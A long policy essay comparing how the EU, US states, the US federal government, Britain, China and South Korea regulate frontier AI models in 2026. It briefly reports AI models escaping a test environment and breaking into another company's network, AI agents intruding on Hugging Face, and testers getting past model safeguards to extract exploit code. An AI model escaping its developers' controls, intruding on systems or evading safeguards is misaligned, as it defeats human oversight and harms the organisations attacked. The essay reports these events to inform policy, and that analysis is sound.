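In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) reported 26 at the start, so the list has shrunk, but the large companies are still on it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and must show in other ways that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

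Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", TechRepublic reports. Meta was then known for open-weight models, which a provider can't monitor or restrict after release. But in April 2026 it released a closed model, Muse Spark, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Many of the chapter's measures are far easier to apply to a closed model, so Meta now has less practical reason to stay out. In July 2026 it signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, the European Commission reports, so it doesn't reject EU codes on principle.

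None of the major Chinese developers has signed the Code. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories, and they are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that they also stayed out of the labelling code. According to that article, Chinese developers that commit to the EU market might trigger China's own limits on sending frontier weights abroad, but if they stay out, they face higher compliance costs and have no say in the rules. European companies are adopting their models anyway. Siemens, for instance, is building Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software.

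Signing doesn't change a provider's duties under the Act, but it changes how the provider proves compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that hasn't signed must report what it does instead, and the Commission expects it to compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi says signatories can expect smaller fines. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code.

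The protection is limited, because following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory can also withdraw at any time. The AI Office has promised to review the text at least every two years, and when it updates the Code, companies must decide whether to sign the new version. Some might not sign one that was much stricter. The Code still affects Meta, which rejected it, because Meta has to explain how its own approach compares with the Code.

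### Would a European code change models everywhere?

Supporters of the Code hope for a Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argues that the EU can export its rules without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. Bradford calls it the *de facto* effect when companies sell the European version of their products everywhere, and the *de jure* effect when other governments copy the law, sometimes because companies that already comply lobby for it.

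Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, sets out five conditions that must all hold. The regulator needs a large market, the institutions to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something inelastic, such as consumers rather than capital, that can't move away to escape them. Production must also be non-divisible, so that the company prefers one standard worldwide. This can be for legal reasons, as when a global merger can't go ahead in only some countries, or for technical or economic ones.

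Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, turned the last condition into a calculation. A company that has made a compliant product for Europe has already paid the one-off costs. It will sell that product everywhere if

C > V + L,

where C is the cost of creating and maintaining a second, non-compliant version, V is the extra running cost of compliance outside Europe, and L is the revenue that the European version loses there. If a second version costs €40 million, and compliance outside Europe costs €15 million plus €10 million in lost sales, the company sells one version. If European rules make the model annoying to use and the lost sales rise to €60 million, it makes two.

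C is highest when the two versions have to diverge early in development, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". They predicted an effect for some foundation models, particularly if compliance required different initial training, but they were writing about the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which had no rules for such models. Their best precedent is data protection, where 58 percent of popular websites let American users both erase their data and take it elsewhere, both of which are rights under European law.

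Europe meets the market condition for frontier AI, though by a smaller margin than for cars or food. A provider of a closed model can easily delay its European launch by blocking users there. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU about two months later. In 2024 Meta went further and withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Both companies stayed in Europe, but they showed that a provider can offer some products there while delaying or withholding others.

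Institutional capacity is the weakest of Bradford's conditions, for the reasons the chairs gave. Political will has held so far for these rules, even though the Commission has postponed others. The inelasticity condition holds for European consumers, who can't leave, but business customers can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it themselves. Huxiu mentions an Estonian company, Floxy, that cut its costs about 92 percent by switching to DeepSeek. A developer without European staff or assets also has little to lose by ignoring the Act.

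Divisibility varies by commitment. A provider would not train a frontier model twice to satisfy the AI Office, so its decisions about training data affect every user. Securing model weights in a Texas data centre protects Europeans and Americans alike, and a test of whether a model can attack hospitals is as relevant in Chicago as in Lyon. But the provider can vary refusals, usage monitoring and access by country with a few lines of code, which puts C close to zero. It can also send reports only to Brussels. The Code should therefore have its greatest effect abroad on testing and security, and its smallest on what a model will do for users outside Europe.

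### What companies have done so far

Many of the practices in the Code predate it. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and twelve companies had done so following a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., July 2025) collects what leading companies had already promised or done on each measure in the third draft. This overlap suggests that the drafters relied heavily on existing practice. That made the Code easier to sign, but it also means that a company having a framework in 2026 is weak evidence that the EU made it write one.

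*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries like aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. The commitments were often so vague that a reader couldn't predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The researchers used a stricter standard than the Code's and could read only public documents, so the low scores don't prove that any company broke the Code. The AI Office receives unredacted frameworks and reports, which may be better. But if they are as vague as the public versions, the Office has few commitments specific enough to enforce.

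Bengio and colleagues also reported in February 2026 that outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks were still limited, partly because no standardised external audits existed. They cited a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. Signing the Code differs from making those promises because a regulator can ask a company about its commitments and, since August 2026, fine it for refusing to answer.

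*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, as that date approached, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. Given the timing, enforcement is the obvious reason for publishing it. However, a company can describe existing work in the Code's terms without changing the work, so the Code's clearest effect so far is on paperwork. Companies write the Model Reports and send them to Brussels because of European law.

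Other organizations also use the Code as a standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) applied the Code's rule on outside evaluators to eight developers, four of which (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) had never signed it. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety and security chapter might shape what people worldwide expect of frontier developers. The evaluation group METR wrote a model framework for companies to adapt, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on a similar California law. A company that adopts it can satisfy both governments with one document, as Bradford's theory would predict, but outsiders then cannot tell which law led the company to adopt it.

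### Assessors inside the companies

Companies changed their conduct most in autumn 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders with desks, badges and nearly the same permissions as the company's own risk staff. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

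These arrangements can give outside evaluators longer and broader access than the Code requires. A signatory can satisfy the Code's rule on outside evaluators by giving a qualified team the model and about 20 business days before release. Embedded assessors can stay after the release and, if their scope allows, watch how the company uses its unreleased models. They could notice that staff had ignored a worrying result, which a visiting team would rarely see. But the company chooses its assessors and can end the arrangement, since no law requires it.

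It is unclear whether the Code caused this. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, Constantin (2026) points out that much of what Amodei proposed had been law in the EU since August 2025, and that his post didn't mention Europe. Amodei wrote about AI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face, and asked the US government to let competitors coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Then, at the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

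Meta accepted audits by signing the Washington accord, after rejecting the Code in Brussels. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but not the accord. If the Code were the main reason companies invited outsiders in, we would expect its signatories to lead and Meta to hold back. The incidents of 2026 and politics in Washington explain the embedded assessors better. The Code probably made accepting them a smaller step for Anthropic and OpenAI, since both had already committed to outside evaluation under it and the Commission's new powers gave them a reason to look cooperative. But no evidence shows that either company would have acted differently without the Code.

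### The objection that companies grade themselves

Some of the strongest supporters of the rules doubt that the rules can work in their current form. In November 2026, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Code's structure supports their objection, because the provider estimates its own training compute, writes the risk scenarios, sets the tiers, picks the outside evaluators and decides whether the result is acceptable.

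Defenders of the Code can reply that most regulation begins with self-declaration. Taxpayers fill in their own returns, and the system works because the authority audits some of them and punishes lies. The Code gives the AI Office the material for such audits. The Office can compare random samples with a provider's summary, read the outside evaluators' report, and ask for the records behind a decision. Employees can also contradict the provider's account through the Office's whistleblower channel.

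The comparison with taxes holds only if the AI Office carries out audits. Repeating the tests for all four compulsory risks on 30 models, at 20 business days per test, would take one team 2,400 working days, or about eleven years. With three or four people per team, the Office would need 33 to 44 evaluators to finish within a year, which is roughly its whole evaluation unit. But it could fully test five or six models a year with a fraction of those people. If providers didn't know in advance which models it would choose, each would have a reason to report honestly.

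## How other governments regulate the same models

The AI Office is one of several authorities that oversee the same models. For example, a company in San Francisco might earn $20 billion a year, train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and sell access to it in Europe, the United States, Britain and South Korea. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it sends the AI Office an unredacted safety framework and a report on each model. California requires similar but shorter documents. Britain tests models like this one, but only if the company agrees.

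### California and New York

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP therefore falls in the EU's upper tier but outside the Californian law. Most of the law's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

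Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. California goes further than the EU here, and its officials could learn of an unreleased model before the AI Office does. But the developer writes the summary itself, and the law doesn't let officials demand the test results behind it.

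California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". The last condition leaves a large gap for attacks that people direct. If two criminals used a model to shut down 300 hospitals, the developer would have two days to tell the EU's AI Office. But even if patients died, it could argue that it didn't have to report the attack to California because humans had directed it.

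The developer has 15 days to report an incident that meets the definition, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine in Europe would be 600 times as large. SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to stop a model. It protects employees who report dangers, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address safety risks.

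The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The act repeats California's computing threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write further reporting rules and charges developers for its costs.

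In New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with a state office to develop or operate a frontier model. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The much stricter version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

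### Washington has an order and many bills

The US Congress has passed no law on frontier models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

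An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress. The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), but that law isn't about frontier risks. The White House has also renewed its call for Congress to override state laws. In response, Senator Brian Schatz and colleagues introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the December order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*.

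The US federal government relies on agreements for its own access to models. The consultancy EY reports that on 5 May 2026 the administration announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers, which let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation see their models before release. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* created a wider framework on 2 June. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval.

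This framework has some advantages over the EU's. The NSA knows more about attacking computer networks than any European regulator and measures what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it. But the order covers only cyber ability, and a developer can't tell from any public document whether its model is above the threshold.

Participation is also less voluntary than it sounds. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreign access to two Anthropic models. On 26 June OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration, according to Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). These restrictions give companies good reason to volunteer. Warner and four other Democratic senators asked for a law instead, because customers who can't predict whether an American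 model will stay available may switch to a Chinese one. The senators also asked which officials decide, under what authority, and how a company can appeal, all of which European law specifies for the AI Office.

The bills before Congress in autumn 2026 differ most in what they would let the government do about a dangerous model. The lightest is a transparency bill from two Democrats and two Republicans, including Schatz. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, would enforce its disclosure requirements, as Gold reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). The strictest, proposed in 2025, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model, even as open weights, unless they take part in a federal evaluation programme. Violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update. Its sponsors, the Republican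 Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September, as Solender wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

Other proposals lie between these. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to use it, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Three Senate negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have discussed requiring developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under their proposal, the government could block certain models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe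 models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from Reuters and adds that the draft would override state AI laws. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their first draft, from June, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version narrows that override to three functions and adds an emergency power. Large developers would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. The bill counts a developer as large if it has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development within three years. This would include a young company that has raised billions but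 sells little. California's revenue test excludes such a company, and the EU's fines for it would be small because they are based on turnover.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Code of Practice lets each company set that standard. The American definition is the same for every company, but a developer could use it to justify a great deal of danger by predicting large enough benefits. OpenAI has endorsed the plan for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

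### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The developer could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

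Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The government would have to prove an imminent risk in court, and evaluators would need no licence, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a release legally harder than it is today. The main difficulty is proving that the risk is imminent. A model that could help to make a biological weapon is dangerous on the day of its release, but the attack might come a year later, and nobody could show beforehand that it was about to happen.

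Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language and left out some things it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and rejects it because a company that circulates a draft is telling lawmakers what it would accept. A high bar would protect developers from sudden, unexplained orders like those the senators complained about, but a duty to give reasons and a quick appeal would do that too, without requiring the government to wait until the danger is imminent. Anthropic has called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

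### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Any bills the current Congress hasn't passed when the new one meets in January 2027 will lapse. Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which would normally go to its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell. In October she proposed mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers, as Stiffler reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

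The president can still veto any bill, and Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to overrule him, so the election has done more to protect the state laws than to produce a federal one. Safety and consumer groups want Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed, and a Democratic majority is unlikely to abolish California's law in exchange for weaker federal duties. A compromise that pairs strict federal duties with a limited override of state laws looks possible, since the FRONTIER Act already does this and has a sponsor from each party.

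### Britain, China and South Korea

Britain set up its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 as part of the government's technology department. No statute gives it powers, so it tests models by agreement with their developers, who can refuse to cooperate or release a model despite bad results. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, roughly three times as many people as the AI Office's evaluation unit had a year later. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and found a way around the safeguards of every system it examined. It also reported that some safeguards had become harder to break. Its experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The government promised in July 2024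 to legislate for the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

China regulates services more than models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt purely internal development. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, in practice before launch. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed this filing. The technical standard for the assessment requires testers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. Since September 2025, providers must also label AI-generated content,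 both visibly and in the file's metadata.

The Chinese test has pass marks, which the EU's Code of Practice lacks. But the test is mostly about political content, discrimination and personal rights, and a model could pass it while being very good at breaking into computer networks. China addresses the risks of loss of control and weapons mainly through a voluntary governance framework. None of this applies to the Californian company in the example because, like OpenAI and Anthropic, it doesn't offer its model in mainland China.

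South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, resembles the EU's law most closely because it also combines duties for high-impact uses with duties for very large models. Its implementing decree sets the threshold for these models at 10^26 FLOP. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, maintain a system for responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The minister can investigate a company and order it to end a violation. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

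### The rules side by side

| | EU | California and New York | US federal government | Britain | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding or voluntary** | Binding law with a voluntary code | Binding (New York from January 2027) | Voluntary framework | Voluntary agreements | Binding | Binding |
| **Threshold** | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Classified, based on cyber ability | None | Public services that could influence opinion | 10^26 FLOP for the safety duties |
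| **Testing before release** | Provider must test; the Code adds outside evaluators | Provider publishes summaries of its own assessments | Government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners | The Institute tests if the company agrees | Security assessment and filing | Provider assesses its own risks |
| **Incident reporting** | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None in the order | None | Within hours for serious cybersecurity incidents | No fixed deadline in the Act |
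| **Power to stop a model** | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | None | None in the order; export controls can cut off foreign users | None | Regulators can suspend or block a service | Minister can order an end to a violation |
| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York | None | None | Depends on the law broken; 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | 30 million won |

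The EU, California and New York all require developers to have a safety framework, and one document can serve for all three, as METR's template shows. A careful company could reuse much of it in South Korea. It would still need to track incident-reporting deadlines separately and have a lawyer decide which legal definition each incident meets.

The governments' powers differ much more. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network. The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under California's definition, an escape that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.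 The same event can therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California, where OpenAI is based.

### One comprehensive law or several smaller ones

Supporters of a single law emphasise certainty. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law on frontier AI would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the state laws, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The cost falls most heavily on companies too small to keep a legal team in each jurisdiction. A single law can also cover more, as the AI Act does. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, whereas the AI Act also covers copyright and risks to health and fundamental rights that fall short of 50 deaths. A law that spans many countries also gives regulators more bargaining power, since a country such as Belgium could hardly threaten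 to ban a frontier model by itself.

Separate laws are faster, however. A Californian state senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and it applied within a year. The EU could not enforce the AI Act's model rules until more than five years after the Commission's first draft of the act. Britain had an experienced testing team before those rules applied. Smaller jurisdictions can also be closer to the companies. California's attorney general can sue most of the leading American developers in their home state without going through an authorised representative, and the employees most likely to notice a problem live there.

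Separate rules are also easier to correct. New York replaced its whole law before it took effect, and from January 2027 a California agency must recommend every year whether to update the thresholds. The EU's threshold hasn't changed since 2023. But separate rules are also easier to weaken, and New York's replacement removed the only clause that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. Congress can also override state laws with a single act, and California's SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

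The EU has stronger powers than the smaller jurisdictions but is slower. No American state or British agency can order a company to withdraw a frontier model, and South Korea's fine is too small to deter one. But if the Commission never uses its powers, a British team with real access to models may learn more and prevent more harm than a European office with better legal rights. The EU would do well to keep its single enforcer and copy details that work elsewhere, such as California's quarterly summaries on internal use and the FRONTIER Act's spending test.

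### Where the EU is itself fragmented

The AI Office enforces the EU's rules for models, but many other authorities deal with the harm done using them. If criminals use a model to shut down hospitals in four member states, the developer reports to the AI Office. Each hospital must also send an early warning to its national cybersecurity authority within 24 hours under the NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law. If the attackers took patients' records, the hospital has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. In that case, reports could go to eight national authorities, two in each country, as well as the AI Office. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for such reports.

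Unlike the AI Act, a directive has to pass through national parliaments. Member states had to put the NIS2 directive into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of them that they hadn't finished. National security stays with the member states, so a German intelligence agency that discovers a foreign model attacking power stations has no general duty under the AI Act to tell the AI Office.

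National action can also be an advantage. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and controls. The authority changed a frontier company's conduct more than three years before the Commission could enforce its model rules. It acted under a general privacy law that applies regardless of how much computing power a model used in training, and it didn't need the other 26 countries to agree. But the order also divided the single market, since people in France could still use a chatbot that was barred in Italy.

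### Attempts at common rules

Governments have tried to narrow these differences, but their efforts so far have little binding force. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular global dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can require companies to hand over documents. The panel's members took office despite American objections.

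After the midterms, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement. Uuk reports that Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the UN, because incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to recur. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity in the new Congress but expected an agreement to take time. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027, so the administration that most opposes international AI rules will set the group's agenda. Britain chairs the G20 that year and may be a better partner, since its Institute already does the kind of testing an agreement would need.

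Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked the Union to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis and Mark Carney chaired before he became Canada's prime minister. That board has no legal power over banks. Its members agree on standards, put them into their own laws and review one another's progress. An AI board that worked the same way could start with the most routine differences in the table, by agreeing on one definition of an incident and one reporting form. Countries could do this without giving up any authority. However, the financial board had the advantage of starting when every large economy had just suffered from the same crisis and the United States wanted it to succeed.

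Finland and Norway have launched a more ambitious initiative, for an international monitoring body. The body would need access to what it monitors. The International Atomic Energy Agency can send inspectors to nuclear sites because states have signed agreements that let them in. Most of the world's AI chips are in American and Chinese data centres, so a body without those two countries could compare public claims, collect incident reports and test released models, but it couldn't check a secret training run. Norway isn't an EU member, which shows that countries can set up such a body without waiting for the EU.

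The EU could contribute the unredacted reports that providers must send to the AI Office, which few other governments have. The AI Act protects trade secrets, so the EU can't share these reports freely, but the Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators once both sides have agreed on how to protect it. Such an agreement with Britain's Institute would combine the EU's right to demand documents with the Institute's larger team of testers, and it wouldn't need US or Chinese consent.

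## Claude Mythos and the American export order

Britain's AI Security Institute published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic announcing the model in April 2026. No EU body is known to have tested a Mythos model until September. In between, the Commission asked Anthropic for access and received an offer. The American government then barred all foreigners from the company's newest models for 18 days.

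### A model for selected partners

Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the model found thousands of flaws in software that the internet depends on. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of the British institute's simulated attack on a company network without human help. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to a small group of mainly American organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

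Europeans benefited from some of this work, since repairs to an operating system protect users in Europe as well as in the United States. But the model can find flaws in a bank's own software only if someone runs it on that software. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that large American banks could do this, but European banks, many of which rely on ageing software, could not.

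The Commission spent weeks asking for access. At a hearing on 6 May, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament (MEPs) that talks with Anthropic had not secured it. Anthropic had declined to attend the hearing, citing short notice. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that several members said EU rules were insufficient for such models. Thirty MEPs later wrote to Virkkunen to demand access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. By 11 May the Commission had met the company four or five times.

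OpenAI saw an opportunity and that same week offered its own cyber model, a version of GPT-5.5, to the AI Office and to European governments and businesses, along with briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said that AI companies shouldn't be "the sole arbiters of cyber safety".

Anthropic may have had less freedom to make such an offer. Schaefer reports that the White House opposed any wider access to Mythos on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested another reason, that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers and as few leaks as possible. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said that the British institute had a proven record. If he is right, the EU had already missed out on access, for lack of known experts, before any legal question arose.

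Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May, and within days Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. ENISA would join Project Glasswing as the first EU agency to get the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA advises governments and companies on cybersecurity and has no authority over AI developers. It couldn't start at once because the two sides still had to agree on how it would keep the model secure, as Pisonero Hernández explains in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

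### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, before they had agreed, Anthropic released two products built on one model. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions about hacking and most topics in biology. Mythos 5 was the same model without the cyber safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had placed both products under export controls for every location outside the United States and for all foreign persons inside it. The controls also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it switched off both products for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check users' nationality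 in real time. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of American export-control powers of this kind.

According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order denied Europeans an American model because of a capability they could still get from a Chinese one.

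European governments had little influence over what happened next. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Commission also raised the matter with the White House. In the European Parliament, the liberal group Renew Europe condemned the decision on 15 June and called for faster investment in European research and computing power.

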